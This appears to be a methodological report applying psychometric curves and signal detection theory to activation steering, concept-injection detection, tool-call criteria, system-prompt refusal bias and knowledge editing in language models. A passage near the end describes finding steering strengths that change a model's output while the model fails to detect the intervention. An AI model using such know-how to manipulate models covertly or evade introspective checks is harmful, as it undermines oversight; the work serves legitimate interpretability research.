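A hit rate or a forced-choice score describes an observer's performance at one strength of intervention. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to report steering, it reported none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Testing only one of these strengths would have given a poor idea of what the model can detect. Psychophysicists therefore test several strengths and fit a curve, called the psychometric function, to the results.

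### Threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate

The usual form of the curve is

ψ(α) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(α)

Here ψ(α) is the probability that the observer reports an intervention of strength α or, in a forced choice, picks the right item. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic curve:

F(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − θ)))

The threshold θ is the strength at which F reaches one half. The slope β measures how steeply the curve rises, and near the threshold F gains about β/4 per unit of strength. The guess rate γ is the lower end of the curve. In a forced choice among m items it is 1/m, and in a yes/no experiment it is roughly the false-alarm rate. The lapse rate λ is the distance between the upper end and 100%, which is the share of trials on which the observer fails even when the stimulus is very strong. Some lapses are what *Psychometric Functions* calls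 "finger errors", in which a person notices the stimulus but presses the wrong button.

The matched-filter theory gives a slightly different curve, Φ(α√δ − k). It needs no separate guess rate because false alarms come from the same fluctuating evidence as hits. It does not include lapses, so researchers have to add them.

An S-shaped curve is only weak evidence for that theory, because other mechanisms also produce one. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) shows that an observer's best strategy produces an S-shaped curve if telling similar stimuli apart takes effort and one answer becomes more rewarding as the stimulus gets stronger. Larger rewards make this curve steeper and bring its ends closer to 0% and 100%, so an observer's lapse rate may depend on the reward for a correct answer.

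### The cost of ignoring lapses

Suppose an observer has a logistic curve with a threshold of 2 and a slope of 3, never guesses, and lapses on 10% of trials. At α = 2, F is 50%, so the observer detects 45% of interventions. At α = 4, F is almost 100%, and the observer detects about 90%.

A researcher who tests only these two strengths and assumes no lapses will fit the wrong curve. The log-odds of detection are −0.20 at α = 2 and 2.17 at α = 4, so the fitted slope is 2.37/2, or about 1.2, and the threshold is α ≈ 2.17.

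| Strength α | True detection rate | Rate on the lapse-free curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 99.9% |

The threshold is off by less than a tenth, but the slope is only 40% of its true value. A researcher who uses the slope to measure sensitivity will greatly underestimate the observer's sensitivity. The fitted curve also implies 7% false alarms for an observer that makes almost none. A hundred trials at α = 8 would reveal the mistake, because the observer would miss about ten and the lapse-free curve predicts none.

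Lapses also affect thresholds defined by a fixed detection rate. They raise this observer's 75% threshold from α = 2.37 to α = 2.54 and prevent the observer from ever reaching 95%.

### What a lapse could be in a language model

A steered model may give an answer that nobody can score. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered Qwen 3.5 2B from English towards Chinese while it answered 200 multiple-choice science questions. The task was not to detect the steering, but the results show how to separate a failed format from a wrong answer:

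| Condition | Correct, all questions | Valid answers | Correct, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 86.4% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 92.5% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | – |

Moderate steering lowered the score mainly by disrupting the answer format, whereas the prompt lowered it mainly through wrong answers. The 92.5% doesn't prove that moderate steering left the model's knowledge intact, since the 26 questions without a valid answer may have been harder than average. Strong steering raised the lapse rate, λ, to 100%. In a steered model, λ can depend on α, although the standard formula treats it as a constant.

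Grading errors can look like lapses too. Fonseca Rivera and Africa checked 200 graded responses by hand. Three of the 100 that the grading model had counted as detections were denials, such as "I detect nothing", and one of the 100 that it had counted as non-detections was a real report. Counting denials as detections raises the lower end of the curve, and missing real reports lowers the upper end. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also told the grading model whether each trial contained an injection, which could have biased its judgement, but it agreed with a simple keyword search more than 99% of the time, so any bias was probably small.

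A grader's mistakes can change the shape of a curve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" and used a larger model to judge whether each output expressed the concept. The resulting curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the grader had wrongly counted as evil. A more precise grading prompt removed most of this rise.

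Refusals and denials are harder to classify. If a model denies an injection because its criterion is strict, a stronger injection should overcome the denial, whereas a lapse can happen at any strength. In one of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, the prompt discussed one concept while they injected another. Detection was 70% at a strength of 2, compared with 94% without the distracting text, and rose only to 84% at a strength of 16. The distracting text seems to cause some misses that extra strength doesn't prevent, although the model's output can also break down at that strength.

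### Models trained to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on injections of 500 concepts at six strengths from 0.5 to 16. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way up the model. On injection trials, the models learned to give answers such as "I detect an injected thought about {concept}". The training data also included unaltered prompts and random vectors, for which the correct answer was that there was no injection. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

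| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The trained models named the right concept in 67% to 86% of their reports, so they usually did more than notice that something was unusual.

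The paper treats the sharp rise in Gemma's detection between strengths of 0.5 and 2 as confirmation of the matched-filter theory. But the theory's curve has only two unknowns, √δ and the cut-off k, and the results at strengths 1 and 2 set them to 1.4 and 1.25. With those values, Gemma should have reported an injection on 29% of trials at a strength of 0.5 and on 10% of control trials, but it reported none in either condition.

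A lapse rate of about 6% would resolve the conflict. The 94% at a strength of 2 would then be the ceiling, and the curve below it could be much steeper. For example, if the true detection rate at 0.5 was 1%, √δ and k would both be about 5, and the model would have almost no false alarms. Gemma detected about 92% of injections at a strength of 4, no more than at 2, which fits this explanation. But the data cover too few strengths to confirm it, and a ceiling below 100% could also come from a few concepts that the model never detects.

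#### Vectors in other directions

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also computed vectors for the same concepts using other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the usual kind was about 0.8 or higher, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At a similarity of 0.70, it detected 64%. At 0.29, it detected 1% of vectors from principal component analysis (PCA) and 3% from a related method, independent component analysis (ICA).

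These failures might only reflect a higher threshold. If the residual stream varied equally in all directions, then under the theory a vector with a similarity of 0.29 would act like a normal vector at 29% of the strength. An injection at a strength of 2 would then act like one at 0.57, close to the level at which Gemma detected nothing, and doubling its strength should make it detectable. A strength sweep with PCA vectors could distinguish a higher threshold from insensitivity to those directions, since an insensitive model would still miss the vectors at high strengths.

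Gemma answered "no" to every random vector in this test, but it had been trained to do so, so its answers don't show whether it can tell a random vector from no injection.

#### Conflicting false-alarm rates

All seven models had a false-alarm rate of 0% in the main experiment. In a separate test of where in the prompt to inject, Gemma had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%. One condition in that test used the same layer and token position as the main experiment, and Gemma had 84% hits and 5% false alarms in it, which gives a d′ of 2.6. In the main experiment, Gemma had 90.8% hits and no false alarms in 125 control trials, which gives a d′ of about 4.0 with the log-linear correction.

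Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in false-alarm rates, because an observer with a true rate of 5% would get through 125 independent control trials without a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. A difference in training, prompts or grading probably explains it. The difference in false-alarm rates affects the estimate of sensitivity more than the seven-point difference in hits does.

#### Detection without resistance

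The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa recovered some of this loss by weakening the change to the weights. With the change scaled to 70% of its full size, the model scored 66.5% and still detected 77% of injections.

Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Lapses may explain part of this difference. At a strength of 32, the original Qwen 2.5 32B gave incoherent responses 55% of the time, and an incoherent response can't be the intended wrong answer. The trained version stayed fluent, so the steering had more chances to succeed.

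### When stronger steering lowers the score

The standard formula assumes that performance never falls as the strength increases. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a curve that does fall. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain things such as how to calculate a probability while steering it towards an unrelated topic such as human body positions. Sometimes the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Without steering, none of the models they tested restarted in 7,892 trials.

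McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the strength separately for each topic, so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. Unsteered answers scored about 90, and steered answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 means roughly one answer in three stayed on topic. In a second experiment, they tried ten strengths on either side of the calibrated level. Restarts were most common (2.7%) at strengths slightly below that level. At higher strengths, the model increasingly produced repetitive text and recovered less often.

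The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there are only about 226 responses at each strength, so 2.7% is about six responses and the peak rate of successful restarts, 1.0%, is about two. The general shape is easier to explain, since the model has nothing to correct when steering is weak and can't correct anything when it is very strong.

A restart also doesn't require the model to detect the steering itself, because off-topic text alone can trigger one. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. Telling the steered model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but still only about half the restarts improved the answer.

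Something beyond the triggering text may help the model stay on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, text after a natural correction scored 54.5, compared with 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 with no such passage. The wording of the correction may simply be a stronger reminder than ordinary on-topic text.

The theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts that if researchers steer every token of the prompt, the model's output at very high strengths will depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. A "yes" at that strength can't be an answer to the question. For small α, the damage to the model's ability to predict text grows in proportion to α², whereas d′ in the matched-filter theory grows in proportion to α. Halving a small strength therefore halves d′ but reduces the damage to a quarter.

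### Incoherent trials and the rising part of the curve

We can describe a curve that rises and falls by multiplying two probabilities: that the response is coherent, and that a coherent response reports the intervention. In this invented example, the second follows a logistic curve with a threshold of 2 and a slope of 3, and coherence collapses around α = 6:

| Strength α | Coherent responses | Detection if coherent | Detection over all trials |
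|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The curve crosses 50% twice, at α = 2 and α = 6, but only the first crossing is a detection threshold.

Dropping incoherent trials would recover the third column here because coherence and detection are independent at each strength, but they may not be in a real model. Suppose that, at some strength, half the concepts affect the model strongly. It detects 90% of these but responds coherently only 20% of the time. The other half affect it weakly, and it detects 10% of these and always responds coherently. Detection would be 50% if every response were coherent, but it is only 23% among the coherent responses, because most of those come from concepts with weak effects. Researchers should report the share of incoherent trials at each strength, and detection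 rates with and without those trials. Whoever judges coherence shouldn't know whether the trial contained an injection.

Another option is to fit only the rising part of the curve, but researchers then need a rule for where that part ends. If they stop at the highest detection rate they observed, chance will tend to make the ceiling look too high. A separate measure is better, such as the strength at which 5% of responses to unrelated questions become incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* similarly recommends finding the largest strength without clear degeneration and searching below it.

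### Adaptive methods

A fixed set of strengths wastes trials if most of the strengths are far too weak or far too strong. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next strength. In the simplest staircase, the researcher lowers the strength after every detection and raises it after every miss, so the strength settles where the observer detects about 50% of interventions. If the researcher lowers it only after two detections in a row, it settles where the observer detects about 71%, because the chance of two detections in a row is then 50%.

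QUEST+ is a Bayesian method that assigns a probability to each combination of threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate, updates these probabilities after every answer, and picks the next strength that should reduce the uncertainty most. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, compared it with two methods that can concentrate on chosen parameters. All three estimated the threshold and slope about equally well, but QUEST+ was worse at estimating the guess and lapse rates because it used its trials to estimate the threshold and slope. Their own method, a neural network trained to choose stimuli, chose strengths near the threshold to estimate the threshold and slope, and extreme strengths to estimate the guess and lapse rates. An experiment that tests only near the threshold will therefore estimate the lapse rate poorly.

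*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) describes a method that uses data from five previous participants to estimate a new participant's threshold and slope in 30 yes/no trials. When the earlier data were irrelevant, the method did about as well as methods that don't use earlier data. Researchers could treat steering concepts like participants and use the curves from earlier concepts to choose which strengths to test for a new one.

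McKenzie and colleagues found their calibrated strengths with probabilistic bisection, which keeps a probability distribution over where the threshold lies and tests at its median. Each noisy result makes one side more probable, so the next test moves in that direction. Their threshold was the strength at which steering derails most answers. Using the same algorithm to find a detection threshold would require detection reports.

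All these methods can fail if performance falls at high strengths. In the invented example, a staircase that starts at α = 8 would nearly always record a miss, increase the strength and move further from the threshold. Starting low and setting an upper limit avoids this. As with control trials, researchers also need to vary the prompts rather than repeat one.

### Units of strength

Because papers scale their vectors differently, a threshold of 2 means little unless the paper also defines the unit. With vectors of natural length, as in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, the same α is a larger disturbance for some concepts than for others. Srivastav's α multiplies the average distance between the activations for two languages along the steering direction. Srivastav also reports the relative size of the disturbance:

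ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the residual stream before steering and h′ the stream afterwards.

Using the relative size makes comparisons between layers and methods fairer. When Srivastav compared two ways of computing a language vector at matched disturbance sizes, one changed English output to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the other in 11.2%. Comparing them at the same raw α would have mixed the effect of the vectors' different directions with the effect of their different lengths.

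But disturbances of equal size can have very different effects. At one layer, the language vector made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length made 2.7% Chinese. For detection, the matched-filter theory suggests measuring a vector against the ordinary variation in its own direction, as α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) does. Researchers can also express strength as a fraction of the largest dose at which the model stays coherent. This helps in choosing a safe setting, but it hides differences in how much steering models tolerate. Reporting the raw α and ρ, along with the layer and the tokens steered, would let readers convert between most of these units.

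### Averaging over concepts

Even with a good unit of strength, concepts have different thresholds, so averaging over them gives a flatter curve than any single concept has. Suppose half the concepts have a threshold of 1 and half a threshold of 3, all with a slope of 3. Average detection rises only from 25% to 75% between α = 1 and α = 3, while each concept's own curve rises from about 5% to 95% over an interval of the same width centered on its threshold.

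If each concept's curve is a cumulative Gaussian with a standard deviation of s, and the thresholds vary normally between concepts with a standard deviation of τ, the average curve is also a cumulative Gaussian, with a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²). With s = 0.5 and τ = 1.2, the average has a standard deviation of 1.3 and is 2.6 times shallower than a single concept's curve. Someone who saw only the average would underestimate the model's sensitivity to each concept. Macar and colleagues' strength sweep on Gemma 3 27B averages over concepts that range from almost always detected to never detected, so its slope is probably shallower than the slopes for individual concepts.

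If the individual curves rise and then fall, averaging them also lowers the peak. McKenzie and colleagues saw restarts in 7.4% of responses when they calibrated the strength for each topic, but in at most 2.7% when they used the same strength for all topics, because that strength was too high for some and too low for others. Researchers can fit a separate curve for each concept, or one model in which thresholds vary between concepts, and report the spread of thresholds as well as their average.

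### Comparing effect with detection

An evaluator who wants to steer a model undetected needs to measure how the effect on the output and the model's detection rate each change with steering strength. If the effect rises at lower strengths than the detection rate does, a range of strengths will change the output without being detected.

A small prototype experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested for a range of strengths at which an intervention affects the output but goes undetected. It used three concepts: garlic, silk and wrists. A model rated how much each concept appeared in Gemma's stories and descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 10. For garlic, nearly every setting with an effect above 30% of the scale was detected more than 90% of the time. For silk, one setting had an effect of 48% and no detections, while the output stayed coherent. The error bars for wrists were too wide to tell whether such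 a range exists.

The silk result is weaker than it looks. The experiment measured "detection" by forced identification, so it tested only whether Gemma could name the concept. Gemma may have detected the injection and still output its usual wrong answer, "apple". The silk setting was also the best of a large grid of settings, and the error bars for all three concepts were large. In a setting with 30 trials and no correct answers, the true rate could still be 10%.

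Subtracting one percentage from the other is also questionable, because 48% on the effect scale is an average rating, while a detection rate is a share of trials. A ratio of thresholds avoids this problem. If the effect reaches half its maximum at α = 1 and detection reaches its threshold at α = 2, the ratio is 2 regardless of the unit of α.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of strengths

Real differences are hard to measure when scores are close to their maximum or minimum. Suppose two observers have logistic curves with a slope of 3, no lapses, and thresholds of 1 and 2. At α = 4 they detect 99.99% and 99.8% of interventions, a difference that could hardly be seen in 100 trials. At α = 1.5 they detect 82% and 18%.

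The prototype experiment had a floor effect when it moved from Gemma to Qwen3 32B, which named the right concept once in 14,040 trials. The steering also had little effect on Qwen's stories, whose highest rating was 5.6% of the scale. The doses may have been too weak, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is worse than Gemma at detecting injections of equal effect.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's standard test used strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For Gemma, detection was at its ceiling for at least two of these, and nearly all of the rise in detection occurred between 0.5 and 2. Testing at strengths such as 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 would have measured the threshold and slope much better.

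A short pilot can find the right range by starting at a strength with no effect and doubling it until the output breaks down. In the main experiment, most trials should use strengths at which the pilot's detection rate was between about 20% and 80%. Some should use a strong setting that still leaves the output coherent, to measure lapses, and a large number should be control trials, to measure false alarms.

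The number of trials limits how many strengths are worth testing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) estimates that the 95% confidence interval for d′ is 2.9 wide with 8 test items, 1.2 with 32 and 0.5 with 256. With 32 items at each strength, the interval around an estimated d′ of 1.5 would therefore run from about 0.9 to 2.1. Fitting one curve to all the strengths reduces this uncertainty, provided the curve has the right shape.

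Yes/no and forced-choice experiments need different intervention strengths, even for the same observer. The cautious observer with d′ = 3α and a cut-off of 4.5 is at ceiling in the forced-choice task when the strength is near its yes/no threshold. Near its forced-choice threshold, it almost never says "yes", so the yes/no task is at floor.

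## Before-and-after experiments: does an intervention change discrimination or only willingness to answer?

In the experiments so far, the altered model judged whether someone had altered it. Researchers can also ask it to judge something else, such as whether a request is harmful, and compare its answers before and after the intervention. The intervention may make the model better at that judgement, or only more likely to give one of the answers.

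Accuracy alone can't show whether an intervention changed discrimination (d′) or willingness to answer (c). Suppose a model must decide whether to call a software tool, and half of the trials need a call. With a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.75, it makes half of the needed calls and few unneeded ones, and is right 72% of the time. Lowering c to 0 raises accuracy to 77%, but so does raising d′ to 1.95 with c unchanged. Lowering c further, to −0.75, brings accuracy back to 72%, although the model now calls the tool on 93% of the trials that need it and half of those that don't.

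### Questions with a computed evidence score

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* introduces FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in some physical situation. Each situation has a state v, a whole number that is 0 when everything is normal. A tool moves the state by δμ, where δ is its direction (+1 or −1) and μ is its strength, from 1 to 3. The evidence score is how much closer the tool brings the state to normal:

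ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is yes when ΔU is above zero. In a very dry room (v = −2), a humidifier of strength 2 gives ΔU = +2. In a dangerously wet room (v = +3), the same humidifier gives ΔU = −2. The two questions require the same knowledge about humidifiers and differ only in the state of the room. Language models estimated the properties of each tool, and a fixed rule then computed the right answers.

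The researchers fitted a logistic curve σ to each model's yes-rate:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, so a positive τ means the model answers yes less often than the rule requires. Qwen3 8B has a slope of 0.44 and a τ of 2.78, and its curve gives 42% yes answers at a score of +2 and 11% at −2. Qwen3 32B has a slope of 0.58 and a τ of 0.14, and its curve gives 75% yes answers at +2 and 22% at −2.

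Across 44 open models, discrimination (a) generally rose with size within a family. In a subset of 18 models, a correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The criterion (τ) was less predictable. Two releases of Mistral Small 24B had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10, despite being the same size. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 were conservative.

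The curve describes the models' behavior only roughly, because they responded to the sign of the score and hardly at all to its size. The median yes-rate was 13% to 17% for negative scores and 43% to 52% for positive ones, and it didn't rise steadily within either range. The slope therefore mostly reflects the height of a single step, unlike the slope in a strength sweep. The median yes-rate was 40% at a score of 0, where the questions involve tools that overshoot, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. Models accepted these tools about as often as helpful actions. In 9 of the 21 models the yes-rate never reached 50%, so τ is an extrapolation, and the researchers rely only on its sign and rank.

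A preference for the word "No" also raises τ. To measure this, the researchers asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means that the model would act. If τ_d is the criterion for the evidence and b is the preference for "No", then

τ (normal question) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed question) = τ_d − b

The average of the two is τ_d, and half their difference is b. Qwen3.5 9B had a τ of +3.37 on the normal question, of which b accounted for 3.04, so nearly all of its apparent caution was a preference for a word. Four of the 16 models tested showed this pattern, and the other 12 remained conservative after the word preference was removed. Concept-injection experiments could use the same check by asking a model whether its activations are unaltered, because a model that just prefers the word "No" would then appear to report an injection on every trial.

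### Steering a model towards action

The researchers found a steering direction by training a linear probe to predict each model's own yes-or-no answers from its residual stream. They then added that direction while the model did a different task, When2Call, with 300 requests that needed a tool call and 300 that didn't.

| Model | Call rate, before → after | c, before → after | Change in accuracy (points) |
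|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% → 55% | +0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% → 29% | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47% → 50% | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

Mistral's shift persisted when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured its effect on the other half, but Phi-4's did not. In a larger group of 16 models, steering moved 11 significantly towards action, but only four of those also passed the control tests. These tests compared the shift with the effect of random directions. They also removed directions linked to refusal and sycophancy.

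Sensitivity stayed roughly constant partly because the researchers chose the steering strength with the lowest c among those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. For Mistral, a pure change of criterion from +0.39 to −0.13 should have raised accuracy, because −0.13 is closer to the neutral point. Accuracy fell instead, so d′ must have fallen too. Calculating d′ from the figures in the table gives about 1.1 before steering and 0.9 after. Qwen3 8B's d′ fell less, from 1.41 to 1.32, as the model went from making 244 of the 300 needed calls to 251, and from 90 unneeded calls to 110. Steering mainly moved the criterion in both models, but it also reduced d′.

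Mistral's c without steering is also uncertain. It was −0.04 in a separate run on the whole benchmark, but that run allowed replies of up to 64 tokens, while the steering runs allowed 8. Replies without a readable choice counted as not calling the tool, so the shorter limit may have made the model look more cautious than it is.

Whether a push towards action helps depends on how readily the model already acts. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied six models that called tools too readily on When2Call. They used the models' internal features to estimate a built-in offset towards calling. Steering against this offset improved overall accuracy with little loss of needed calls.

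### Training the shift into the weights

Steering lasts only while the vector is being added. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, the researchers also fine-tuned four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies (distillation). For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. Each cell gives a and then τ, measured on questions kept out of training.

| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
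|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Distillation changed τ in all four models without significantly changing sensitivity (a), and raised accuracy by one to five percentage points. Training on correct answers raised a, brought τ close to zero and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. The gain in a didn't carry over to other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers had similar effects to training on correct ones.

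The criterion shift carried over, but it was much larger on yes/no questions. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, c fell by between 0.55 and 1.97. On When2Call, where the model picks one of four replies, c fell by only 0.04 to 0.07. After distillation, Qwen3 8B chose to act 30 points more often on normal questions but 11 points less often on reversed ones, where "yes" meant not acting, so it had mostly learned to say yes. This may explain why the shift was larger on yes/no questions, but it doesn't account for all of the shift. On the two benchmarks without a yes/no answer, the distilled models' criterion shifted more than that of models that had learned from a copy with an artificially raised probability of "Yes".

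A change of criterion can also look like a change in sensitivity. On QuestBench, the d′ of Qwen3 8B rose by 0.72 after distillation, yet the area under its ROC curve (AUC) fell by 0.012. The cause is unequal variance. If s is the slope of the line that relates z(H) to z(FA), moving along that line changes d′ by

Δd′ = −2Δc (s − 1)/(s + 1)

With a slope of 1.42 and a Δc of −1.99, the formula predicts a rise of 0.69, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain. Its prediction is also close for CaT-Bench, a benchmark about the order of steps in recipes (−0.13 predicted, −0.14 observed), but has the wrong sign for ACPBench, which has only 170 questions (−0.08 predicted, +0.16 observed).

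### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. It changes a model's behaviour without steering or changing its weights. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote 72 system prompts for *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority was expressed at three levels of explicitness, with three wordings at each level. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

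Ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the open models, which show the same pattern when analysed alone.

In all 13 models, c was lower with prompts to refuse than with prompts to answer, averaging 0.30 and 0.55 respectively. At the average d′ of about 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

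The eight priorities also affected d′, which ranged from 2.25 when the prompt told the model to rely on evidence to 2.46 when it told the model to answer. This range of 0.21 is nearly as wide as the 0.25 range in c, so the evidence that prompts mainly move the criterion is the consistency of their effects more than the size. The priorities explained 29% of the variance in c that remained after allowing for the other factors, but only 8% of the variance in d′, and their effects on d′ differed in direction between models.

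The d′ in this study measures how selectively a model refuses, which may differ from how well it recognises harm. If a model recognises a harmful request and offers a safe alternative instead of refusing, the response counts as a miss. The labels are also imperfect. Llama 3.1 8B assigned them from the responses alone, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses. The rater agreed with the labels on 18 of the 21 responses he or she called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 he or she called safe help.

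### An intervention that changes sensitivity

Some interventions change how well a model's answers discriminate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC of the models' answer probabilities. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For example, Gemma 3 12B's d′ on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

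Linear probes on the models' activations could still distinguish human from AI texts, often almost perfectly, even when the models' answers were at or below chance, so the models hadn't simply lost the information. On another task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved several models' answers. Sensitivity measured from answers can therefore rise or fall because the model uses its information differently.

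Laubrock also changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, which should affect only the criterion. The criterion moved reliably in 42 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". But d′ also changed reliably in 28 comparisons. Across all 72, it changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. So small changes in d′ like those in the refusal study are common after a change of prompt, even when the prompt gives no help with the task.

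### Sequential editing and the spread of preferences

An edited model often has to choose between an answer it remembers and one in a retrieved document. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested whether editing 1,000 facts changes this choice for facts that nobody edited. For each of 174 such facts, Anand gave Qwen2.5 7B a passage with a competing answer and measured

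A = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A positive A means that the model prefers the passage. Anand made the edits with a gentle setting of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. For passages with a false claim, these edits reduced the standard deviation of A across facts by 36%. Random noise of matching size reduced it by 2%, and MEMIT, an editing method that calculates the weight changes directly, reduced it by 38%.

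The LoRA-edited model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, exactly as before, but this is weaker evidence of an undamaged model than it seems. All the MMLU scores in the paper are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions. If so, the model got 251 right both times, but not necessarily the same 251. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, also rose from 9.8 to 29.0. General damage still doesn't explain the whole effect, because noise that raised perplexity to 26 and cut MMLU to 37% did less harm to the model's choices on Anand's main measure than the edit did.

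Sensitivity in the strict sense would mean preferring the passage more strongly when it reports a true update than when it makes a false claim. A smaller spread isn't a loss of sensitivity in this sense. If editing multiplied every A by 0.64, the average gap between these two cases would shrink by the same factor as the spread, so d′ and every choice would stay the same.

Anand's main measure rules out such simple rescaling. It ranks the model's decisions by the absolute value of A and calculates the error rate as the model answers more of them, starting with the most confident. The area under the resulting curve rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits and by 0.005 with matched noise. On the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

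But a pure change of criterion can also increase this area, because adding the same amount to every A changes which answers win and which decisions look most confident. The median A did move, by 8.5 towards memory after the LoRA edits and by 1.7 towards the passage after MEMIT. Anand takes the similar harm in both cases as evidence that the model lost more than a preference for one source, but moving a well-placed criterion in either direction would also cause errors.

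Anand's regression gives more direct evidence. Its coefficients imply that the gap in average A between true updates and false claims narrowed by 3.1 after LoRA edits and by 1.3 after MEMIT, so the edited models probably lost some ability to tell the two apart. The spread also narrowed, so the size of the loss in d′ is unknown. Comparing the AUC for true updates against false claims before and after editing would show how much discrimination changed.

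The models also did worse when the retrieved documents included a correct one, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after the LoRA edits and to 45% after MEMIT. This test resembles a forced choice because a general change in how much the model relies on documents wouldn't by itself favour the misleading ones, although the model could also answer from memory.

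### When "no significant change" means no change

A small experiment can easily miss a real change in sensitivity. With n trials of each kind, a d′ near 1.5 and a neutral criterion, the standard error is about 2/√n for d′ and about 2.8/√n for the difference between two independent measurements of it. With 100 trials of each kind before the intervention and 100 after, the 95% interval for the change is therefore about ±0.55. A real drop in d′ from 1.5 to 1.2 would fail to reach significance about 80% of the time.

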